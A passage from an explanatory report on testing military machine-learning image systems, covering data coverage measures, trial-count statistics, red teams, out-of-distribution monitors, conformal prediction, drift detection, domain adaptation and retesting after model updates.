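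Software testers use this method because nearly all failures in ordinary programs involve only a few interacting components. This may not be true of trained models, which also need a different measure of how thorough the tests are. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers of critical aviation software check that their tests exercise every condition and decision in the code. A neural network can pass such a check and still fail on a rare input, because its behaviour depends on the data it learned from.

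Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore applied coverage to data sets. Their first measure is the share of all valid combinations that appear in a data set D. For combinations of t factors,

coverage of D = (t-factor combinations in D) / (all valid t-factor combinations).

The second compares a target data set T, from the place of use, with a source data set S, from training:

missing share = (combinations in T but not in S) / (combinations in T).

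For example, three factors with two levels each (sand or snow, side or overhead view, day or night) make 12 pairs of levels. Suppose the training data show sand from the side by day, sand from overhead by day, sand from the side by night, and snow from the side by day. They cover nine of the 12 pairs, or 75%. The new mission involves snow from overhead by day and snow from the side by night. These two conditions contain six pairs, of which two (33%) are missing from the training data: snow with an overhead view and snow at night. They are missing even though the training data include snow, overhead views and night separately.

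*Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) reports a trial of the measures on a model that recognises aircraft in satellite pictures of California, using about 22,000 images from the south and about 10,000 from the north. A model trained in the south did worse in the north, but a model trained in the north did not do worse in the south. This was consistent with the difference in coverage, as the northern data contained 98% of the pairs found in the southern data, while the southern data contained only 88% of the northern pairs. Variety thus appears to have mattered more than size. However, this is a single comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the worse direction.

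Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a fuller test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They divided the rotated pictures into "covered" ones, whose pairs of levels all appeared in the training data, and those with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered | Missing share |
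|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on pictures with a new pair. Cody and colleagues say this rebuts critics who had claimed that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural pictures. It does show that coverage can pick out hard test cases, but the measure was a poor warning about a new place. The share of pairs in the rotated pictures that were absent from training hardly changed while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, and at 90° the network got four in five of the pictures with no new pair wrong. The opposite measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated pictures, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

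The result also depended on one factor that the researchers had added because it responds to rotation. Without that factor, they found no relation between coverage and error. Testers therefore have to guess in advance what kind of change will matter. The original measures record only whether a pair appears, so one picture of a tank in snow counts as much as a thousand.

Coverage is more clearly useful for deciding what to collect next. Lanus and Freeman cite a study in which developers retrained a model with a small number of pictures from the new location. Choosing pictures that filled gaps in coverage gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

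### How many trials are enough

Covering a condition once shows very little about how often the system fails in it. Suppose a detector has a failure rate p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700.

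A detector that recognises a tank in one frame of a video will probably recognise it in the next, so the frames are not independent trials. A standard approximation of the equivalent number of independent trials is the number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results within a video. With 100 frames from each of 30 videos and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. If the detector makes no errors in the test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 5%, rather than the 0.1% calculated by treating every frame as independent.

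| Test without any failures | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unrelated pictures | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 frames from 300 videos | about 545 | about 0.6% |
| 3,000 frames from 30 videos | about 59 | about 5% |
| 30,000 frames from 30 videos | about 60 | about 5% |

Making the videos ten times longer adds almost nothing. The formula is only approximate here because statisticians derived it for the scatter of an average, not for a test without failures. Testers also can't measure the correlation from such a test, because every result is the same. They have to take it from an earlier test in which the detector sometimes failed.

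The number of test sites matters as well as the number of pictures. If a system passes at five held-out sites, chosen at random from the places where the army might use it, it could still fail at up to 45% of such places, at 95% confidence. Thousands of pictures from each site would not lower that figure.

Trials in familiar conditions, however many there are, cannot establish a limit on the failure rate in unfamiliar ones. Suppose 3,000 independent trials in a desert by day show a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but a tenth of the mission takes place in snow at night. The failure rate in snow at night could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the rate for the whole mission could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.09%.

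Testers need 59 independent trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5% for a single combination of conditions. Doing that for all 4,096 combinations would take about 242,000 trials. Testing only 24 combinations that cover every pair would take 1,416 trials, but would not directly measure the failure rate in the other 4,072 combinations.

### The worst condition beside the average

The Department of Defense guidebook says that systems based on machine learning will typically need separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in 23 combinations of test conditions and 40% in the twenty-fourth. Its average of 92.7% would falsely reassure a commander about to operate in the twenty-fourth, where the detector misses 60% of vehicles.

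The lowest score in a test can also be due to chance. If a detector's true detection rate is 90% in all 24 combinations and testers use 20 pictures of vehicles for each, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one combination will score 75% or less. Testers should retest the weakest conditions with new pictures before they report a weakness or exclude a condition from the envelope. They should take the same care when reporting error rates for each group of people.

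The guidebook also warns that testers may be measuring the wrong thing. In its example, a contractor is rewarded for building a chemical-attack detector that misses as few attacks as possible. Training will then tend to produce a detector with many false alarms, possibly so many that troops can't use it. Overall accuracy is a similarly flawed measure because it gives missing a tank the same weight as mistaking a bus for one. The guidebook recommends that testers compare the developer's measures with what commanders need, early enough for the developer to retrain the model.

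### Shortcuts and disturbances

Testers can look for shortcuts by hiding the vehicle or the background, as Shaya did with radar images. Listing the pairs of features that never appear together in the training data may reveal the risk even earlier. Lanus, Lee and Freeman's slides describe a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. The training pictures had no huskies in snow, and such a list would have included that pair.

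In a disturbance test, testers alter pictures step by step and record the model's score each time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting the results as a "robustness curve", and prefers a model whose errors rise slowly to one that does slightly better on unaltered pictures but gets worse quickly. It also asks for two versions of the test. One applies random disturbances to show how the model copes with ordinary noise. The other uses a program that searches for the most harmful small change to each picture, which shows how badly the model can fail.

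In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch organisation TNO tested how such disturbances affect a classifier that identifies dog breeds. They added one disturbance to each picture (artificial snow, rain, motion blur or one of two kinds of blacked-out area), at a strength between 20% and 80%. The classifier named the breed correctly in 90% of the clean pictures but only 38% of the altered ones.

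Such tests are inexpensive, but artificial snow is only a pattern added to an image. Real snow also covers the ground, hides tracks and changes how a vehicle looks to a thermal camera. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore advises testers to also alter the physical scene when they can, for example by recording a speaker in a noisy room instead of adding noise to a clean recording. For a vehicle detector, that means collecting images outdoors in winter.

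Mathematical proofs can sometimes replace repeated disturbance tests. The guidebook notes that formal methods can in some cases calculate a limit on a trained model's worst errors. But a proof requires an exact definition of the inputs it covers. Engineers can define "every version of this picture with each pixel changed by at most 2%", but they have no exact definition of "every picture of a tank in snow".

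### TNO's method for grouping errors

A disturbance test checks only the problems that testers thought of. To find others, people usually look through a classifier's mistakes for patterns, which is slow. TNO's study tried to automate this with vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. The method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test pictures and record which answers are right.
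2. Use a vision-language model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists.
3. Subtract the average list for the picture's class, such as "truck", so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Sort the pictures into groups with similar remainders.
5. Give a second model a collage of ten pictures from each group, and ask it for five words that describe what they have in common.

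A person can then compare the classifier's accuracy across the groups. On undisturbed pictures of dogs, the method found sensible groups, such as puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows, but left 53% of the pictures ungrouped. The classifier was least accurate, at 71%, in a group described as cluttered and blurry. That group had only 14 pictures, so the low score may be due to chance. On the disturbed pictures, the method put snow and rain in one group, almost all the pictures with blacked-out bars in another, and motion blur and the other kind of blackout in a third. It described the third group as "indoor", which was wrong for many of the pictures.

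Alblas and colleagues then used 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier under test was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The groups mostly separated the pictures by video, which the file names already identified. One group came almost entirely from the second video, and the classifier got only 44% of its pictures right. The second model described this group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and missed the obvious problem, the poor quality of the footage.

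The researchers conclude that the method is not ready to work unaided, though it might speed up human testers in future. They suspect that this is because vision-language models were trained on few pictures of military vehicles, and because the surroundings in those pictures are so similar that the model may not separate the vehicle from the scene. On the Ukrainian pictures, the classifier under test and the tool that grouped its errors also used the same vision-language model, so a feature that the classifier failed to detect might also be missing from the groups. The 289 pictures came from only three videos, which is very little evidence. If results within a video had a correlation of 0.5, the pictures would provide about as much evidence as six independent trials.

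### Adversarial teams and simulation

An adversarial team, or red team, tries to make a system fail. It can use each result to choose the next attempt, which a fixed test plan doesn't allow. If a detector misses a truck under a net, the team can try a smaller net, then a different colour, until it finds the simplest trick that works. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this kind of search because the worst failures may occur in conditions that fall between those a conventional test plan covers.

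A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but its failure to find one may only mean that it lacked time or imagination. Red-team results also don't give a failure rate, because the team deliberately looks for hard cases. If it defeats a detector in 30 of 50 attempts, the detector may still work well against an enemy who hasn't found the same weakness. A red team is also unlikely to find the hidden trigger of a backdoor attack. The National Academies committee proposes that testers plant a trigger themselves and check whether the system's monitors detect the resulting failure. This tests the monitors, but it doesn't show whether an enemy has planted a trigger.

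Simulation lets testers create conditions that are rare, dangerous or secret. The National Academies committee looked at how the chip company NVIDIA tests self-driving cars. NVIDIA replays recorded sensor data, replays recordings with computer-generated objects added, simulates whole drives, and drives real cars on tracks and roads. Recordings are realistic, but the traffic in them can't react if the car under test brakes earlier than the car that made the recording. In a full simulation the traffic can respond, but only in ways that its programmers provided for. The committee found the Air Force's simulation tools ad hoc and hard to expand.

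Another problem with military simulation is that nobody can check a simulated enemy against a war that has not happened. A detector might also score well by using another shortcut, such as recognising simulated tanks by their unnaturally clean edges. Testers can check for this by running the same conditions in simulation and in the field. If a detector finds 90% of simulated vehicles under nets and 60% of real ones, they should not rely on its simulated scores for nets in other terrain. Seif and colleagues propose planning cheap simulated tests and costly field tests together, so that testers can use evidence from one stage in the next. At present, different organisations often run the stages with different aims, which makes their results hard to combine.

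### Lohn's case for testing outside the envelope

Lohn argued in 2020 that testers should also measure performance in conditions a system was not built for. His first point is that AI is unreliable even in familiar conditions. The least demanding aviation standard he lists allows about one failure per 1,000 hours. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36 million in that time, so it would need to be right 99.999997% of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 108 million independent images without an error.

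That comparison is harsh, because one wrong image rarely makes a whole system fail. Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. A camera and a radar that each miss 1% of obstacles would then together miss one in 10,000, but they would miss more if fog blinded both.

His second point is that software that detects unfamiliar inputs is useful if the system can then hand control to a person or stop safely. But a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and a military system with no radio link cannot hand it to a remote operator. The military system has to act anyway, so its owners need to know how well it will perform on unfamiliar inputs.

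Lohn suggests sorting conditions into levels, from familiar to very far from the training data. Testers would estimate how often each level will occur and set a required performance for it. The table illustrates this with three of his levels and invented figures.

| Conditions | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |
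| Somewhat unfamiliar | 8% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| Far from the training data | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |

The overall failure rate is 2.1%, and the rarest conditions contribute more than a third of it. Halving failures in those conditions would help almost as much as halving them in familiar ones. The weak part of the proposal is estimating what share of use each condition will account for. An army can look up how often it snows, but the enemy decides how often to hide vehicles under nets, and will do so more if the nets work. Testers can at least repeat the calculation with different shares and report how much the answer changes.

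### The objection that nobody can test everything

Sixteen factors with four levels each would give more than four billion combinations, and real conditions don't fall into just four levels. Critics can reasonably ask whether any affordable test justifies trusting such a system with lives. The guidebook accepts that testing can't cover every combination, as do NVIDIA's engineers, who told the National Academies committee that no known formal method can demonstrate that an AI system is correct.

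An army can make testing more manageable by restricting how it uses a system. If it uses a detector only against armoured vehicles, in one region, in daylight and with one type of camera, it has far fewer conditions to test. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of testing, but it requires the army to keep the system within those limits in a war, when commanders will want to use it elsewhere. The army also gives up some of the flexibility that made AI attractive.

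Testers can sample conditions instead of testing them all, as a pollster samples voters. Sampling requires no assumption about how the model behaves between test points, but the sample must come from the conditions of use. Nobody has a list of the scenes in a future war to sample from, as a pollster has a list of voters, so the statistical guarantee covers only the conditions that testers were able to sample.

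Testing pairs of conditions reduces the number of tests, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three or more conditions coincide. The invented envelope has 1,280 combinations of three levels, and covering them would take at least 64 tests. That many tests would still be practical in simulation, but much less so with real vehicles in snow.

Armies already trust people without testing them exhaustively. A driver passes a short test, gains experience under supervision and can lose the licence later. Lohn thinks licensing AI in a similar way is promising, but not for the near term. He points out that human operators differ, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so a single thorough test programme can serve them all, but any weakness it misses will be in every copy an army fields.

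## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and updating models in use

However well an army tests a model, once fielded it will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs). The army can add software that detects these inputs and withholds the model's answer, or it can change the model so that it handles them correctly. Tamang and colleagues argue that models need both abilities. A model should still recognise a known tank in snow, but a new type of vehicle may not fit any of its labels, in which case it should give no answer.

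### How a monitor works

A monitor runs beside the model and scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor lets the model's answer through. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor either abstains, meaning it withholds the answer, or hands the input to a person or a simpler fallback.

The right fallback for an unfamiliar input depends on the system's job. An analyst can look at a puzzling satellite image an hour later. A drone without a radio link can't get a human decision, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it breaks off the attack. Breaking off usually protects civilians, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a real missile through.

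Most monitors use one of three scores. The simplest is the model's own confidence, which is expected to be lower on unfamiliar inputs but can be very high even on inputs far from the training data. The second is the distance between the new input and the nearest training examples, measured in the network's internal representation. The third is how much several models disagree about the input when they were trained identically except for their random starting numbers.

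Researchers often grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show how much work the monitor would create at the threshold an army would use.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar.

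| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 15% of the flagged images are unfamiliar, because such images are rare. At a minute per image, one analyst would need almost ten hours to check all the flagged images. If 1,000 of the images were unfamiliar, 67% of the flags would be correct.

Suppose the model misreads 5% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and makes 555 errors in all. If the analyst spends those ten hours on the 585 flagged images, they will cover about 79 of these errors, compared with about 32 in 585 images picked at random. The monitor therefore makes better use of the analyst's time than random selection, but it misses 476 errors, about 470 of them on familiar images.

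### A monitor tested on radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a distance monitor on military radar images. The team came from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and the company Dynetics. They trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated images of ten vehicles with heavy random noise added, and examined four copies closely. Their monitor works as follows:

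1. Run a reference set of familiar images through the network, and record the 256 numbers it computes for each image just before choosing a label.
2. Scale each list of numbers to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each reference image, find the distance to its nearest neighbour in the set.
4. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
5. For a new image, find the distance to the nearest reference image, and flag the new image if that distance is above the threshold.

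The table gives the range across the four copies.

| Test images | Share flagged | Classified correctly, not flagged | Classified correctly, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real, steep angle | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |

The monitor flagged every photograph of small household objects and every image of pure noise, so it can catch gross mistakes such as a feed from the wrong sensor. It was much less informative on vehicles. It flagged roughly half to nine tenths of the clean simulated images, though the classifier identified nearly all of them correctly. The classifier misclassified 8% to 24% of the real images that the monitor passed as familiar. At the steep angle, the copy with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although that test had only 114 images.

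Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor cannot replace measuring accuracy. It is still somewhat useful, because on the real images at similar angles, the flagged images contained between 23% and 56% of each copy's errors but made up a smaller share of the images.

### Why an unfamiliar input can look familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better threshold would not solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it placed them close together in its feature space, and a distance monitor scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a network that separates tanks from trucks by their tracks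 might confidently classify a tracked excavator as a tank.

Confidence fails for a different reason. It measures how strongly a model favors one known label over the others, and this can be low even for a familiar picture, for instance one that shows two kinds of object. Li, Lu and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on 14 models. Thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

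Disagreement among models also becomes a less reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs as developers add training data, because the models come to agree more, even on such inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues found that showing a model some unfamiliar pictures during training, as the random-noise remedy for overconfidence does, helped to detect most new classes but cut accuracy on altered pictures of the familiar classes by more than 10%. They also tried adding a class for "anything else". A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of other things, rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. An army that trains such a class on last year's unfamiliar vehicles can expect it to work best on new vehicles that resemble them. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest had an error of over 5% that no score based on its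 features could remove.

This critique applies to monitors that rely on what the classifier or a similar model has learned from pictures. Software can also compare the mission's date, location, sensor, height and viewing angle with the operating envelope. If developers tested a detector only in summer, a date check can flag every image taken in January, even if the network's features for winter and summer images are similar. The date check can't detect an unfamiliar vehicle on a summer day.

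### A guarantee that depends on familiar data

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, such as "tank or armoured carrier". It guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time, which is a stronger assurance than a warning score.

Developers set aside 99 labelled pictures and score each by how poorly the model's answer fits the correct label, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that label. They take the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new picture, the software outputs every label that scores at or below the threshold.

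If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This holds however bad the model is, although a poor model produces larger sets.

The proof no longer holds if the new picture comes from a different source. Snow, for example, may raise the scores of most pictures, so that far fewer than 90% fall below the threshold. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of the same-source assumption "all too common". *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in the base rate is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 98% of civilian vehicles and 58% of military ones. With 80% civilian traffic, the average is 0.8 ×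 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. With half the traffic military, it is 78%. The guarantee covers only the average, so the sets can keep failing on one kind of vehicle even when the average holds. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that if the new mix is easier, the sets are instead larger than they need to be.

If the army has labelled pictures from the new place, recalibrating on them restores the coverage guarantee there. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses in place of those labels. This recovered some of the lost coverage in their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, but the sets of possible labels grew. Their theory also assumes a limit on the size of the shift. An officer who gets "tank, truck or bus" for every picture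 learns little, even if the right label is in the set.

### Watching for drift

Drift detectors compare a batch of recent inputs with a batch from training, because one strange picture may be a fluke while a whole day of slightly strange pictures suggests that conditions have changed. For a single measurement, such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new pictures that fall below each value and finds the largest gap between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a case study of data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found gaps of 0.68 to 0.96 in the conformal scores on the tasks where the guarantee failed worst.

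When n new pictures are compared with a large archive of old ones, a gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.34 for 16 pictures and 0.17 for 64. If snow cuts the share of pictures below some brightness from 50% to 20%, the true gap is at least 0.30. The test would usually detect this gap with 64 new pictures but would often miss it with 16. Running the test every hour at this level would cause about one false alarm a day.

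In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), Almansour and Tonguz compared batch tests with monitors for single images. They trained networks to recognise types of scene, such as coastline, in one collection of aerial images, then tested them on another. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, and a more modern network's fell from 99% to 91%.

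Batch tests generally detected the move more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, though one test did well even with 16. Monitors that judged one image at a time reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. When their threshold was set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other kind. They took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. A batch test has to wait for enough images to arrive, a delay the study left out because it depends on the mission. A drone that sends a picture every two seconds needs about two minutes to collect 64.

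In these experiments, the whole batch came from the new collection. If only 1% of the pictures are unfamiliar, they can move the gap by at most 0.01, and by the formula above an army would need about 18,500 pictures to detect them. Batch tests therefore suit changes in season, sensor or terrain, but detecting a rare new vehicle still requires monitors that check single images.

Neither kind of detector measures accuracy. The same change of collection lowered one network's accuracy by 14 points and the other's by seven. Concept shift, as with the adopted civilian truck, may leave the pictures unchanged, so the detectors raise no alarm. Someone has to label a sample of recent pictures to find that kind of error.

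### Intrusions, malware and shelf life

Computer networks generate huge numbers of dated records, which makes them a good place to study drift. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, examined data for detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. Both kinds of data showed distribution shift, and how easily a test could detect it depended on the dataset.

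They also found that recency matters as well as quality. But discarding old records leaves less data to train on, which limits how good the model can be.

RAND recommends splitting the data into segments to see how performance changes over time. Developers can then estimate a decay rate and from it a shelf life, the time until a system needs complete retraining. Suppose a detector finds 96% of intrusions in the month after training and 90% three months later. If it keeps losing the same proportion each month, the monthly decay rate is

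ln(0.96 / 0.90) / 3 = 0.0215,

and the detection rate will reach 80% after ln(0.96 / 0.80) / 0.0215 = 8.5 months. RAND also advises running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a further check.

Estimating a decay rate requires data collected over a long period. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on records that span a few hours to a few weeks, and instead uses traffic that Kyoto University recorded over about ten years.

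An opponent can change tools overnight, which a shelf life based on steady change does not account for. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes a classifier that separates malicious from harmless traffic. Its score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.82 when the timing of actions became more realistic and at 0.83 on a larger dataset. When internet address lookups came to dominate the traffic, the score dropped to 0.27, a relative fall of 69%, because of the changed mix of traffic rather than ageing. An army could therefore treat the shelf life as the latest date for retraining and use drift tests to catch sudden changes before then.

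### Moving a detector to a new region

Methods for adapting a model to a new place differ in what data they need from it. Tamang and colleagues distinguish between transfer learning, which uses labelled examples from the new place, and domain adaptation, which usually uses unlabelled ones. Domain generalisation uses no examples from the new place and is meant to prepare the model for any change.

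In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), mainly from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted car detectors to aerial pictures of Utah. They had fully labelled pictures from New Zealand and from DOTA, a mixed public collection. For Utah, they used only a label for each small picture recording whether it contained a vehicle.

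The team first trained an image generator to produce pictures in the style of both the original place and Utah. Inside the generator, a map shows which parts of a picture correspond to the word "car". These maps look similar for both places, even though the pictures don't. The team trained a detector to find cars in the maps for the original place, used it to label generated pictures of Utah, and trained the final detector on those labeled pictures.

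| Detector | New Zealand only | Adapted | DOTA only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

The scores are average precision in Utah, out of 100. Adaptation raised them by 4 to 23 points, and the detectors that had done worst abroad tended to gain the most.

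The same experiment included five methods that use no labels from Utah, and in nine of ten comparisons they did worse than the same type of detector without adaptation. One of them lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 53.1 to 29.0. This fits the earlier theorems, which prove that unlabelled pictures alone cannot guarantee success. The crude yes-or-no labels therefore seem to have mattered a great deal. Providing them still took work, since the Utah training set has more than two million small pictures, though each label takes far less work than drawing boxes. The method that uses these labels also has trouble separating vehicles that stand close together, which could matter for a parked convoy. Because the only class is small vehicles, the experiment did not test whether the method can tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

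### Turning ordinary pictures into infrared ones

Infrared cameras can show vehicles at night and through some camouflage, but labelled infrared pictures are scarce. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch organisation TNO tested whether colour pictures converted to infrared could fill the gap. They trained image generators on matched colour and infrared pictures from three drone collections, used the generators to convert colour pictures from two other collections, and added the results to a detector's training data. One of these two collections resembled the original three, but in the other the drone flew much lower.

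| Added to the training data | Score, similar collection | Score, low-flying drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour pictures turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Generated infrared, three versions of each picture | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Grey pictures and generated infrared, one version | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real infrared from the new collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Turning the pictures grey gave about half of the gain from real infrared on the similar collection, and 30% on the other. Much of the benefit came from showing the detector the new scenes, heights and angles, which an army can do without a generator. The generated heat patterns helped more on the low-flying drone's pictures, where the change was larger.

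No generator can tell from a colour picture whether an engine is warm, so it can only copy heat patterns from its training data. One of the generators made detection worse, cutting the scores to 46.3 and 21.1. It sometimes moved the vehicles, but the labels stayed at their original positions. Eker and colleagues discovered the problem because they had real infrared pictures to test on, and an army without such pictures could have unknowingly fielded the worse detector.

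### What an update costs

New data can make a model better in one place and worse in another, as extra drone pictures did to one detector in the European tests. Eker and colleagues trained on the old pictures together with the new ones, and scores in the original conditions fell by at most 0.4 points. Keeping old examples harms a model when their meaning has changed, as with the adopted truck.

Models are harder to update for new types of target than for new conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that common targets far outnumber rare ones in real radar data, which biases a model towards the common types. An enemy's latest vehicle will at first be the rarest type in the data.

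Fresh labels are scarce in war, and training a model on labels it produced itself can reinforce its errors. Suppose the model scores a certain kind of truck at 0.6 for "military", and the software labels every picture above 0.5 as military. The next version trains on these labels and, after one round, classifies all such trucks as military with near certainty, although nobody has checked any of them. Keeping only the most confident labels avoids this case but still reinforces the model's confident mistakes. The feedback loop between patrols and records is similar.

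Some methods update the model continuously as new inputs arrive. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested several designed to ignore objects of unknown classes while adapting to changes such as blur. The methods struggled to do both, and they used some unknown objects in their updates. Continuous updating has another drawback for weapons, because the model used in an attack is no longer the one that passed testing.

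Any update to a model weakens the existing test evidence, which applies only to the old version. If each version needs 3,000 trials, monthly updates require 36,000 trials a year, and testers need new pictures for these trials.

### Retesting after an update

The National Academies committee proposed testing a model against simulated enemy actions throughout its life, including while developers retrain it and adapt it to new places. May Casterline, a data scientist at Nvidia who co-chaired the committee, told Federal News Network that the Air Force needs "a test infrastructure that can keep up with that pace". Testing usually ends when testers hand an aircraft over to its operators, but Casterline said testing of AI has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

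Testers can save effort by comparing the new version with the old one. Wherever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate.

Testers can measure how often the old and new versions of a model disagree without labeling any pictures, so they can use thousands of recent ones from the front. If the old version fails on at most 0.1% of these pictures and the two versions disagree on 2%, the new version fails on at most 2.1%. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, people would need to label only the 200 on which the versions disagree to find out which is better. The 2.1% limit holds only if the old version's failure rate still applies to the recent pictures. If conditions have changed, which is often why the developers retrained the model, both versions may make the same new mistake.

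An update can improve a model's average accuracy while introducing harmful errors. Suppose that on 1,000 labelled pictures the new version corrects 40 old errors and makes 25 new ones. Its accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the versions were equally good. If most of the 25 new errors are buses that the old version recognised, the army should not field the update, whatever its average accuracy. Testers therefore need a fixed set of cases that every version must get right, as well as new pictures for estimating the failure rate. Units should also be able to return to the old version if the new one fails.

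### Logging failures

Retesting depends on finding out where the model fails in use. For each case, a useful log would record the input, the model's version, its answer and confidence, the monitor's score, the operator's decision and, when someone later establishes it, what the object really was. Developers need the version number to tell whether an update fixed or caused an error, and they need the operator's decision to tell whether the operator caught it.

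Operators tend to report failures they notice, but they may never learn that they struck the wrong vehicle or overlooked one. In the earlier example, a log that kept only flagged images would also omit the ten unfamiliar images that the monitor missed and about 470 errors on familiar ones. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the images the monitor did not flag. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among those images is below 1%.

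The sample has to cover each place, season and type of civilian vehicle separately, because 300 images from one front cannot establish the rate on another. In the weeks after a move, an army could check a larger share of images and let the model handle fewer cases alone. That takes analysts' time when they are busiest, and a commander under pressure may prefer to raise the monitor's threshold. The log should record that change too, since the drop in flags would otherwise look like an improvement in the model.

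## What law and military rules require, and what is done

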